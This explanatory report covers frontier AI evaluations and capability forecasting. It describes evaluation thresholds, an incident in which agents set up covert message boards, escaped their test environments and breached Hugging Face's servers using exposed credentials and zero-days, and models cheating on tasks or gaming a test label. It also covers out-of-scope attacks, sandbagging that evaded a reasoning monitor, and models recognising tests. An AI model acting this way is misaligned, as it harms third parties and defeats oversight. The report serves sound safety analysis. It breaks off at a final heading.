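METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 considered three dangers. The model might automate AI research, which METR defined as making researchers more than ten times as fast. It might replicate on its own, by acquiring computing power and money and evading attempts to shut it down. Or it might sabotage AI development, including by misleading researchers about its own abilities. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and judged that all three dangers would need much more ability than that. (METR later revised the estimate to 214 minutes.)

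METR stated its margin as an amount of progress. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, METR expected its conclusions to hold even if the next model improved on GPT-5 by as much as GPT-5 had improved on o3. METR estimated o3's horizon at an hour and a half at the time, and GPT-5's was about 1.5 times as long. Another improvement of that size would bring the horizon to roughly three and a half hours. METR was willing to vouch for progress only up to that point, and the dangerous level could be much higher.

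A margin of this kind has a weakness, which METR acknowledged in its next report. If evaluators promise only that a model will stay safe until it improves by a certain amount, they haven't said how long that will take. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR switched to a period of time and asked how capable OpenAI's models could become within six months. Its calculation had three steps:

1. Estimate a range of plausible growth rates from OpenAI's past models, together with a range of plausible horizons for the new one.
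2. Project each combination forward, starting 60 days before the tests in case OpenAI had already been using an equally capable model internally.
3. For each future date, take the 97.5th percentile of the projections, a level that only one projection in 40 exceeds.

This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR raised this to a generous upper bound of 20 hours to allow for other ways of doing the calculation. It then argued that even a 20-hour horizon would not be enough for research automation or rogue replication. METR left sabotage of the developer out of this report because it had struggled to decide which kinds to cover and thought that a convincing assessment might require much closer work with the company.

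The argument about research automation depends on how long people need to check an AI's work. If checking code takes 10% as long as writing it, an AI that writes code instantly can make an engineer at most ten times as fast. METR thinks that checking, understanding and correcting code in detail often takes longer than that, so a speed-up of more than tenfold would require the AI to work with almost no supervision. But a model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 20 hours would probably reach 80% success only on tasks of about five hours, and it would still fail too often to be left unsupervised.

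Rogue replication would be harder still, since the AI would have to run complex operations reliably while police and fraud teams looked for it. METR also pointed out that AI agents tend to do worse in real settings than on benchmarks. Agents that could solve many hour-long programming tasks had made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party.

METR checked how much its own choices affected the estimate. Some tasks were faulty, and the model had cheated on others. A monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating. METR read the flagged runs, confirmed cheating in 14, and counted those as failures.

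| How METR counts the results | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Without seven faulty tasks | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Cheating counts as success | about 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Both changes | about 5 hours 15 minutes |

Even the last estimate is far below 20 hours, but its 95% range extends to 17.4 hours, which would leave little room for another six months of progress. METR had good reasons not to rely on that estimate, since it considered the 14 runs unambiguous cheating.

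The weakest part of the argument is the last step, which infers danger from a model's time horizon in hours. No experiment shows how long a horizon a model would need to replicate on its own, so METR had to rely on judgement. It had also built very few tasks of 20 hours or more. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an earlier checkpoint of it failed all five attempts at each of two such tasks, but a model with a 45% chance of success on a task would still fail five attempts in a row about 1 time in 20. METR also stated that its conclusion assumed no algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing power.

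### When evaluators cannot rule it out

Anthropic reached the second verdict in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold concerned help for people with basic technical training who want to make or obtain a biological or similar weapon. Anthropic compared people who planned how to acquire such a weapon with the model's help with people who had only the internet, and the first group scored 2.53 times as high. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, though it had ruled this out for every earlier model. It therefore released Opus 4 with stronger protection against misuse and against theft of its parameters, without concluding that the model had reached the threshold.

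An uplift of 2.53 is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do unaided. It could mean an increase from 1% to about 2.5%, or from 30% to 76%. Having a better plan on paper is also different from being able to build a weapon, as the laboratory trial with 153 participants suggests. These are reasons to doubt that Opus 4 was past the threshold, but they don't show that it wasn't.

Similarly, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, because the model exceeded the company's guideline scores on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge. One of those three results is uncertain because Astra refused to answer many of the questions. It answered 63.3% correctly, and the guideline was 80%, the score of an expert consensus. If every refusal counts as a correct answer, Astra's score is 90%. Its knowledge is probably somewhere between those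 figures, and OpenAI uses the higher one because a user who got past the refusals might get the answers.

A company that requires proof of danger instead can face disputes over its safeguards, as OpenAI did in February 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) writes in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that critics accused OpenAI of skipping a safeguard its framework required, protection against misaligned behaviour when the company uses a model heavily for its own research. OpenAI replied that the framework required this only if the model also had long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated it.

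"Has not demonstrated" is a much weaker standard than "we can rule it out". A model can fail to demonstrate an ability because nobody has tested it well. OpenAI had also set no separate threshold for long-range autonomy, so outsiders had no agreed test for checking its answer. Five months later, OpenAI's models operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the models in the Hugging Face breach clearly had long-range autonomy. Those models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the breach doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about it, but it does suggest that a company that waits for a model to demonstrate an ability may first see that ability in an incident.

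### The Hugging Face incident

The breach grew out of an attempt to measure cyber abilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to training runs in May and June. Agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet through an internal service for installing software. The service broke down under the load in early July, and OpenAI erased the messages when it rebuilt it. OpenAI then restarted its cybersecurity evaluations, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

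Most of the activity came from a research model that was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol and that OpenAI had never intended to release. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents looked for answers elsewhere. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed by accident, combined them with previously unknown flaws, and spread through Hugging Face's servers. Some GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined in.

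Many of the agents had already got the required answer by cheating. They kept attacking for days because they had read the published description of the test and believed that the grader would also check their method. OpenAI's version of the grader did not, so the further attacks did not improve their scores.

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. It could have noticed much sooner, because an internal team had seen an agent use the message board in late May. The people who handled the July breakdown did not know how significant that was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs of models exploiting flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

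Critics argued that the models had already reached Critical. OpenAI's definition of Critical covers a model that can find and exploit zero-days "of all severity levels" in many hardened systems, or one that can carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Nolan that the unreleased model very much appeared to meet the definition. Johnson agreed, based on what he called a plain reading. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about this.

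The phrase "all severity levels" can be read strictly or loosely. On the strict reading, a model must be able to produce exploits at every level, including the most serious. Johnson noted that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not be enough, and that the model might first have to take control of the core of an operating system. On the loose reading, a zero-day of any severity counts. The Hugging Face attack is much better evidence of Critical ability on the loose reading than on the strict one.

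"Many" is also vague, since the agents attacked a handful of organizations. The critics have a stronger case on the part of the definition about whole attacks, which contains neither phrase. The agents devised a long attack and carried it out over several days, without anyone asking them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI could still have questioned whether Hugging Face was a hardened target, or whether the attack was new enough to count. It could also have argued that the framework describes what one model can do, whereas many agents carried out this attack and shared their discoveries. That last argument would not be very reassuring, because an attacker can also run many copies of a model.

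Under the framework, a Critical rating requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after the breach, but it never rated the research model Critical. It later described Astra as the first model to receive that rating.

### The Astra decision

On 7 August, less than three weeks after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model that had played no part in the breach. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. On that conclusion alone, OpenAI moved tests into isolated environments, restricted network access and strengthened the protection of Astra's parameters. It also began monitoring every use of Astra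 as an agent, including in training, and paused any work that did not yet meet the new rules.

On 1 September, OpenAI changed the verdict to Critical. The first evidence came from ExploitBench, which tests a model on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried. The benchmark counts the best of five attempts, so Astra may have failed some attempts.

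Astra may have read about the flaws during training, which makes its perfect score weaker evidence. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different known flaw and used that instead. OpenAI avoided this problem in a new test by using 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra got V8 to run code of its choosing far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used far fewer tokens. During the test, it also found and used two zero-days, which it could not have memorized.

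Even the fresh test starts with a flaw that someone else found. The Critical definition requires a model to find the flaw itself, so OpenAI's experts set Astra to work on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, both hardened. The experts could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but could not give it ideas or steer it away from dead ends. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents at once.

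After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then realized that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that version, which it did after another 12 hours. Astra took no more than 12 hours to find several unknown flaws in the operating system and use one to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

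Other results support the rating less clearly. OpenAI also tested the models on 22 targets, 21 of which involved zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. Irregular, the security firm behind CyScenarioBench, gave Astra 226 challenges that involved real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol, and its solutions included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

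OpenAI's case for "many hardened critical systems" therefore rests on two thorough demonstrations and a larger number of successes against weaker targets. Two systems are arguably not many, and the OpenAI system card doesn't explain how many would be enough or what "all severity levels" means. Still, a browser and an operating system are among the best-defended software in general use, and a model that can break into both within two days can probably break into many other systems. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to choose the lower rating, which makes its choice of the higher one more credible.

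OpenAI released Astra on 3 September despite the rating, but limited who could use its most advanced cyber abilities. It had restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, four days before announcing the rating, after putting new security requirements in place. When evaluators can no longer show that a model is unable to cause the harm, they now also weigh its alignment and the quality of its oversight.

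### Weak elicitation

Evaluators can underestimate a model if they test it with unsuitable agent software, the program that lets a model run commands and keep track of its work. This can happen even with software from the model's own developer. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's agent software, but under an hour with OpenAI's Codex. METR thinks Codex suits a different style of work.

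GPT-5's cyber tests produced a similar surprise. A smaller version, GPT-5-thinking-mini, did much better than the full version on OpenAI's simulated networks. OpenAI thinks this is probably because the full version tended to stop sooner. The full model is presumably more capable than the smaller one, so its score must have understated what it could do.

Evaluators also run short of time. METR had about two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and near the end OpenAI told it that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally repeat them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra. AISI ran out of time before it could test how well monitors would catch Astra during long tasks. Short tests are a poor basis for concluding that a model is safe, though they can establish that it is dangerous if something goes badly wrong.

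### Saturated and faulty tests

A test is saturated when the best models score so highly that their scores no longer distinguish them. OpenAI retired two of its older cyber tests for this reason before it assessed Astra, and is considering retiring two of the four biology tests. A saturated test can still show that a model has reached some minimum level, but not how far above that level it is, which evaluators need to know when there is a higher threshold to assess.

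METR tried to find the ceiling of its tests by imagining an agent that matched the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. This agent's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15.5 hours without the faulty tasks. METR's upper bound of 20 hours was therefore beyond what its tasks could reliably measure. If a model had reached that level, METR would have needed new tasks to confirm it.

Some tests also measure the wrong thing. In a biology test that OpenAI has since retired, a model had to pick which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Only one ever did, and OpenAI found that some earlier checkpoints had worked this out from a label in the test software that contained the words "single true".

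With replacement tests, evaluators face the problem of choosing a cutoff score. OpenAI now uses four tests of biological design to judge whether a model is near the Critical threshold in biology, and Astra fell short on all of them. On one, it scored 0.528 against a guideline of 0.600. On another, its best score was 0.45 against 0.75. OpenAI set three of the guidelines partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and says those three were difficult to set. A slightly lower guideline would have put Astra above it on the first test, so that result is weaker evidence than the second that Astra is below the threshold.

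### Models that recognize tests

Models increasingly detect that they are being tested. GPT-5 once correctly named the METR task it was working on. In Apollo Research's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41% of samples, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same effort setting. At the highest effort setting, Astra's rate was 51%.

A model's awareness that it is being tested is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. The model can still do its best, so a high score remains informative, but it may behave well only because it knows it is being tested. Apollo Research concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

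Bad behaviour in a test is also ambiguous. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated world where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more clearly. Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in it. The result is much less worrying if Astra attacks only when it is right that its surroundings are simulated. However, AISI notes that in earlier real incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits.

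### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* lists cases in which GPT-5 underperformed on a test to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal. Apollo designs its scenarios to provoke deception, so these cases show that GPT-5 could sandbag but provide little evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

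METR looked for sandbagging, or strategic underperformance, mainly by reading the models' reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped show that the model was probably not sandbagging. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning and found no sign of sandbagging. It checked many of them with a GPT-5-based monitor that had detected 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test, so the monitor would probably have detected frequent sandbagging but might have missed a rare case. METR also argued that a model that often failed at tasks of a few hours was unlikely to keep up a sophisticated deception without leaving traces.

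Both arguments are weaker for Astra. OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and both lowered their scores from 84.8% to 68.9%. It then told them to hide what they were doing from a monitor that read their reasoning. The monitor still caught almost every case for Sol, but it caught fewer than 11% for Astra, and none for Astra on a programming test. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if it tried to sandbag in secret.

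This does not show that Astra has sandbagged without instructions to do so. Sandbagging casts no doubt on Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity, because a model can't fake a working attack on a browser. But it could explain OpenAI's other two verdicts, that Astra is below Critical in biology and below High in AI research, because a model that was hiding its abilities would get low scores in both. For biology, OpenAI also tested a version of the model that it had not trained to refuse dangerous requests, which reduced the risk that refusals would lower the scores. That version could still underperform on purpose.

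### Developers who judge themselves

The company that built a model usually decides whether it has reached a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership decides. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that this lets OpenAI set its own conditions for ending a halt in development. OpenAI's framework requires a halt only until the company has specified safeguards that would meet its own Critical standard, and the company also judges whether they do.

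Lack of time can affect a company's judgement as much as self-interest. *Parv Mahajan's Shortform* criticizes Anthropic's assessment of the biological risk from Claude Opus 5. The model roughly matched or beat Mythos 5 on nearly every automated test, but Anthropic did not have time to study how much it helped people. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was probably less dangerous, partly because it was a weaker model overall and partly because an early checkpoint had done worse on one long biological task. Mahajan agrees with the conclusion but considers the reasoning deeply flawed. An early checkpoint is weak evidence, given how much Mythos Preview's success rate differed between two checkpoints.

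Outside evaluators help, but they depend on the developer for access and information. In reaching its conclusions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR assumed that OpenAI had honestly answered a list of questions, such as whether it had trained the model to hide its reasoning. METR did not verify the answers. OpenAI also had a legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change any of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

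Outside evaluations also often happen late. METR pointed out that if it had found serious risks in GPT-5, the best time to act would already have passed, because a model can automate research or sabotage its developer before public release. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) proposes periodically assessing each company as a whole instead of one model at a time. Such an assessment could cover unreleased systems like the research model behind the Hugging Face breach, which a test before public release would have missed.

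## What scaling laws can and cannot predict

Evaluators would have more time to prepare if developers could predict, before training a model, which thresholds it would cross. This takes three steps: predicting the model's error in guessing text from its training compute, its benchmark scores from that error, and its success rate at a real plan from those scores. Developers can do the first step quite well and the second roughly for some benchmarks, but nobody has a formula for the third.

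### From compute to prediction error

A language model's prediction error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gives the correct token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 90% has a loss of 0.11. The most widely used scaling law for loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training data. A, B, α and β are positive constants that researchers estimate from models they have already trained. A/N^α is the extra error from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the extra error from having too little data. E is the irreducible error, which remains however large the model gets, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

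Training compute C is roughly 6ND. If the developer splits it optimally between parameters N and data D, the reducible error L − E is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α + β)). With round values of 0.3 for both α and β, the exponent is −0.15, so a hundredfold increase in compute halves the reducible error. The 900-fold increase from GPT-5 to GPT-7 on the compute ladder would cut it by 64%.

The constants in scaling laws are hard to estimate. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, and as a result developers trained several early language models on too little text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that scaling laws from small models are often unreliable because researchers haven't tuned the training settings well enough. They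 fitted laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no law. With 64 they found a rough one, and with 256 an accurate one.

Even a well-tuned law is less reliable far from the data it was fitted to. Lourie and colleagues compared independent fits, each based on 128 training runs. The fits agreed closely near the sizes of the trained models but diverged at much larger sizes, because their estimates of E varied widely. Frontier developers can fit their laws to far larger models, so they probably extrapolate better. But they are also extrapolating to the largest models ever built, so they have no data at that size to correct a mistake.

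### From prediction error to benchmark scores

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it may not reflect changes in a particular ability. Working attacks on software make up a tiny share of what people write, so a model could get much better at writing them with almost no change in its loss.

Loss tracks ability if the training data stays the same. Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size or design. This no longer holds when the data changes. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on ordinary web text. That ranking had a correlation of only 0.36 with their ranking on hard reasoning benchmarks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.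 A developer that changes its data and post-training for each new model can't assume that a lower loss will bring a matching gain in every ability.

Forecasters therefore often use a score for general ability, z, instead of loss. They relate it to a benchmark score y with an S-shaped curve:

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(az + b))).

The constant a sets how steep the curve is, and b sets where it rises. If a is 1, successive one-point gains in z raise the benchmark score from 5% to 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The same improvement in general ability adds 7 percentage points at the bottom of the curve and 23 in the middle.

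A forecast of a dangerous ability would be most useful while models still fail at it, but that is also when the curve is hardest to fit. If every existing model scores close to zero on a test of the ability, the scores show little about how much more general ability a model needs before it starts to succeed. Scores near the top also help little, because the test is saturated.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

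In 2022, researchers noticed that scores on some tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, stayed flat as models grew and then suddenly jumped. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it, larger models had it, and extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. This raised the worry that a developer might get no warning before a model acquired a dangerous ability.

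Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. As Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) summarize the finding, a sudden jump on one metric can be a smooth rise on another. Suppose a model has to give a five-digit answer, and its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%. Its progress looks gradual if the test gives credit for each digit, but its score goes from 3% to 33% to 77% if all five must be right.

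Schaeffer's argument implies that forecasters can anticipate a jump in capability by tracking the smoother metric. The ability to cause harm can still have an abrupt threshold, because a multi-step plan fails if the attacker gets even one step wrong.

Some benchmarks remain hard to predict even with better metrics. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier study in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. Performance on some tasks declines as models grow, and on others it declines before improving. Lourie and colleagues attribute part of the problem to training in several stages, since poor settings at one stage carry over into the next and eventually affect the benchmark score.

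*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained to extend a model's accuracy curve from its earlier scores and its loss on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve. That average is impressively low, but safety depends on particular tasks, and a forecaster could still miss a jump in accuracy on a dangerous one.

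### Better predictors in 2026

The best score developers have achieved with a given amount of compute is easier to predict than a particular model's score. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 model checkpoints to estimate a "capability boundary", the score that 98% of post-trained models fall below at a given level of pre-training compute. At 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of Alexander's figure for GPT-4, this boundary is 83% on an instruction-following test and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

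Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundaries lasted by fitting them to older models and checking them against models released in the following months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, the boundary kept rising. For models with 13 billion parameters, it rose from 3% to 94% over the period their data covers, compared with a rise from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a test that relies more on knowledge. Forecasts of mathematical ability based on model size alone would have been badly wrong within a few years.

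These checks covered only the range of compute that the older and newer models shared, so they tested whether better post-training would make the boundaries outdated, but not whether the curves hold for larger models. Even an error of two percentage points could matter for safety, because up to 4% of models might exceed a boundary that only 2% should, and those models could be the dangerous ones.

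A developer can also look for signs that a model is close to solving a task it still fails. Patel and colleagues gave models expert solutions and measured how closely their predictions matched the text at each token. A model that can't yet finish a task may still predict the crucial steps of an expert's solution. A combination of these measurements ranked the 18 reasoning models with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss. It also roughly halved the error in using early training results to predict a model's later accuracy, across an 18-fold increase in compute.

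A forecast that holds over an 18-fold increase in compute could give developers early warning of a dangerous ability, after about 6% of a training run's compute, if they have expert solutions to a safe stand-in task. But an 18-fold increase is smaller than the increase in compute from one model generation to the next.

### Six routes to a forecast

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of predicting the scores of the best models. Each starts from either training compute or release date. Two predict the benchmark score directly with an S-shaped curve. The other four use a straight line to predict a general-ability score, then an S-shaped curve to convert that into a benchmark score.

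The researchers tried two measures of general ability. One combines a model's results on many benchmarks, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The other is the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. To test each route, they fitted it to the older models in a set of 38 and predicted the newer models' scores on six benchmarks. An error of 0.10 in the table corresponds to about 10 percentage points.

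| General-ability score used | Error starting from compute | Error starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Combined benchmark score | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The most accurate method used release date to predict a combined benchmark score, then used that score to predict performance. Release date reflects improvements in algorithms as well as growth in compute, though it has no effect of its own on a model's ability. The method's advantage is uncertain because few models are at the frontier at any time and some of the test periods lasted only two months. Release date also did slightly worse than compute when each was used to predict performance directly, without a general-ability score in between.

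The researchers based their forecasts of AI agents on Chatbot Arena ratings, the second-best method, because nearly all leading models had a rating. They made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. Low elicitation meant using their own simple agent software, with three tools and a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens per task. High elicitation meant the best publicly reported results. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple software and 62.2% with the best software on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems.

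### How the forecasts turned out

The forecasts were for January 2026. The table compares them with the closest available results, from models released between September and December 2025.

| Benchmark and elicitation | Forecast | Actual score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, low | 54% | 76.4% (Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) | 22 points too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, high | 87% | 80.9% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 6 points too high |
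| Cybench, low | 55% | 55% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Close, but on weak evidence |
| Cybench, high | 66% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 16 points too low |

The largest prediction error was on SWE-bench Verified with simple software. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives every model a single tool, the command line, and reports the 76.4% in the table. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports that the benchmark's own team got a similar result in February, when Opus 4.5 scored highest at 76.8%.

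The comparison isn't exact, because models now reason at length by default and Vals AI sets their token limits as high as possible. GPT-5.2 used an average of 2.09 million tokens per problem, more than the cap in the original study. This heavier token use also explains much of the forecast error. The researchers had warned that their forecasts left out the growth of inference compute and might be too low.

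The forecast for high elicitation was more accurate. Anthropic reports the 80.9% in its system card for Opus 4.5. Pimpale's method had predicted a 33-point gap between scores with simple and elaborate software, but the actual gap was less than 5 points. Models had probably learned in training to do much of what the elaborate software used to do.

The Cybench results show how misleading the forecast could have been for safety. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag challenges. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 succeeded in 82% of attempts on a subset of them. This is 16 points above the high forecast, even though the score counts single attempts and an attacker could try again. The low forecast has no close match. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous abilities, lists Sonnet 4.5 at 55% in September 2025, four months before the forecast date, while Anthropic's own figure for that model is 60%.

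The study also forecast when models would reach 90%:

- On SWE-bench Verified with high elicitation, the forecast was March 2026. Inside Job's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Mythos Preview at 93.9% in April.
- With low elicitation, the forecast was January 2028. Vals AI already had ten models above 90% by 1 September 2026, at least 16 months early.
- On Cybench with high elicitation, the forecast was December 2026, with a 95% interval that began in April. Opus 4.6 came out in February and scored 100%, according to *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview.

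The Cybench score covers only 35 of the 40 challenges. If Opus 4.6 had failed the other five, its total would have been 87.5%, so it may not have reached 90%. Even so, a developer who relied on the central forecast would have expected ten more months to prepare.

### Why pre-training is no longer enough

Pimpale's measure of compute counts only pre-training, which was the main source of progress for most of the models in the study. Reinforcement learning has since weakened the relationship between pre-training compute and ability. In this kind of post-training, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Two models with the same pre-training compute can therefore have very different abilities, as the rapid gains in mathematics show.

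The developer's choice of training tasks also affects which thresholds a model reaches. According to SecurityWeek, Claude Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but well behind it at turning them into working attacks. Anthropic attributes the gap to its decision not to train Opus 5 directly on offensive cyber tasks. No one could have predicted that decision from pre-training compute.

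The same model can also score differently depending on how much compute it uses at inference. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B solved nearly twice as many problems on SWE-rebench, a programming benchmark, when it reasoned at high effort. Forecasters need to specify the token budget as well as the training compute, and they may need to revise their forecasts when inference gets cheaper.

A model's performance also depends on its agent software. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that GPT models did better in OpenAI's Codex than with a plain command line. The gap ranged from 4 points for GPT-5.4 to 25 for GPT-5. If a developer tests small models with poor software and an attacker uses a large one with good software, the developer's forecast of the large model's capability will be too low even if the scaling law is correct.

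### From benchmark scores to a real plan

Even a developer that could predict every benchmark score exactly would not know whether a harmful plan would work. For example, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100% on Cybench, but only Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step corporate attack.

Most benchmark tasks also take much less time than a multi-step plan. Of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, 194 should take a person less than 15 minutes and only three more than four hours. In Vals AI's tests, Opus 4.5 solved 88% of the shortest problems, 40% of the one-to-four-hour problems, and none of the three longest. Its overall score of 76.4% mostly reflects its results on the shorter problems.

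A model can also score well by memorizing answers. Anthropic describes a mathematics problem that Opus 4.5 answered correctly despite faulty reasoning. In the last line the model had to add 27,903 and 32,768, and it wrote 237, which is the correct answer to the problem but not the sum. Anthropic concluded that the model had probably memorized the answer, and found copies of the questions and solutions that its filters had failed to remove from the training data. A real target may not match anything in the training data, so an attacker can't rely on memorized answers.

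The same system card gives two examples of benchmark results differing from performance on real work. Opus 4.5 just reached the scores Anthropic had set as early warnings that a model might automate AI research, but none of the 18 employees Anthropic surveyed thought the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. In a biology trial, people using Opus 4.5 scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors than people using earlier models, but their remaining errors still made their protocols unworkable.

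Anthropic decided that the model was below its threshold for helping a state with a less advanced biological weapons programme match the most advanced ones, but said this was less clear than it would like. The decision was difficult partly because Anthropic had a limited understanding of the states involved, the abilities they would need, and how those abilities would translate into risk. More accurate scaling laws would not have supplied the missing information, some of which is restricted.

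### What a developer could forecast before training

A developer can still estimate how much compute a model would need to reach a warning score. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the leading ones, proposes doing this for general and dangerous abilities. The company would set its own threshold scores, well below human expert level, and report its forecasts to an outside auditor every three to six months.

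For example, suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP scores 10% on a cyber benchmark and one trained with 10^25 FLOP scores 25%. If scores follow an S-shaped curve, the odds of success triple with each tenfold increase in compute, here from 1 to 9 up to 1 to 3. If the warning score is 60%, the developer would expect a model to reach it at about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. But if better prompts would have raised the second model's score to 30%, the estimate falls to 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third as much. The developer should therefore treat the forecast as a range and act on the lower end.

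The template sets stricter rules for a company once its models reach the frontier or the warning scores. Before training a larger model, the company would have to write a safety case, an argument that the next increase in scale won't take the model past a dangerous threshold without the necessary safeguards in place. The argument would draw on test results, scaling laws and transcripts of the model's work, and a third party would have to approve it. If the company couldn't make the case, it would have to halt development.

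Besides using the forecast, METR would have the company retest its models after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computation. In the example above, that increase could raise a model's score from 25% to 39%, so a warning score needs a margin at least that large. The company would also retest every six months, even if it had not trained a larger model, because better post-training can push a model past a threshold without more pre-training compute.

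## How forecasts of threshold dates have fared

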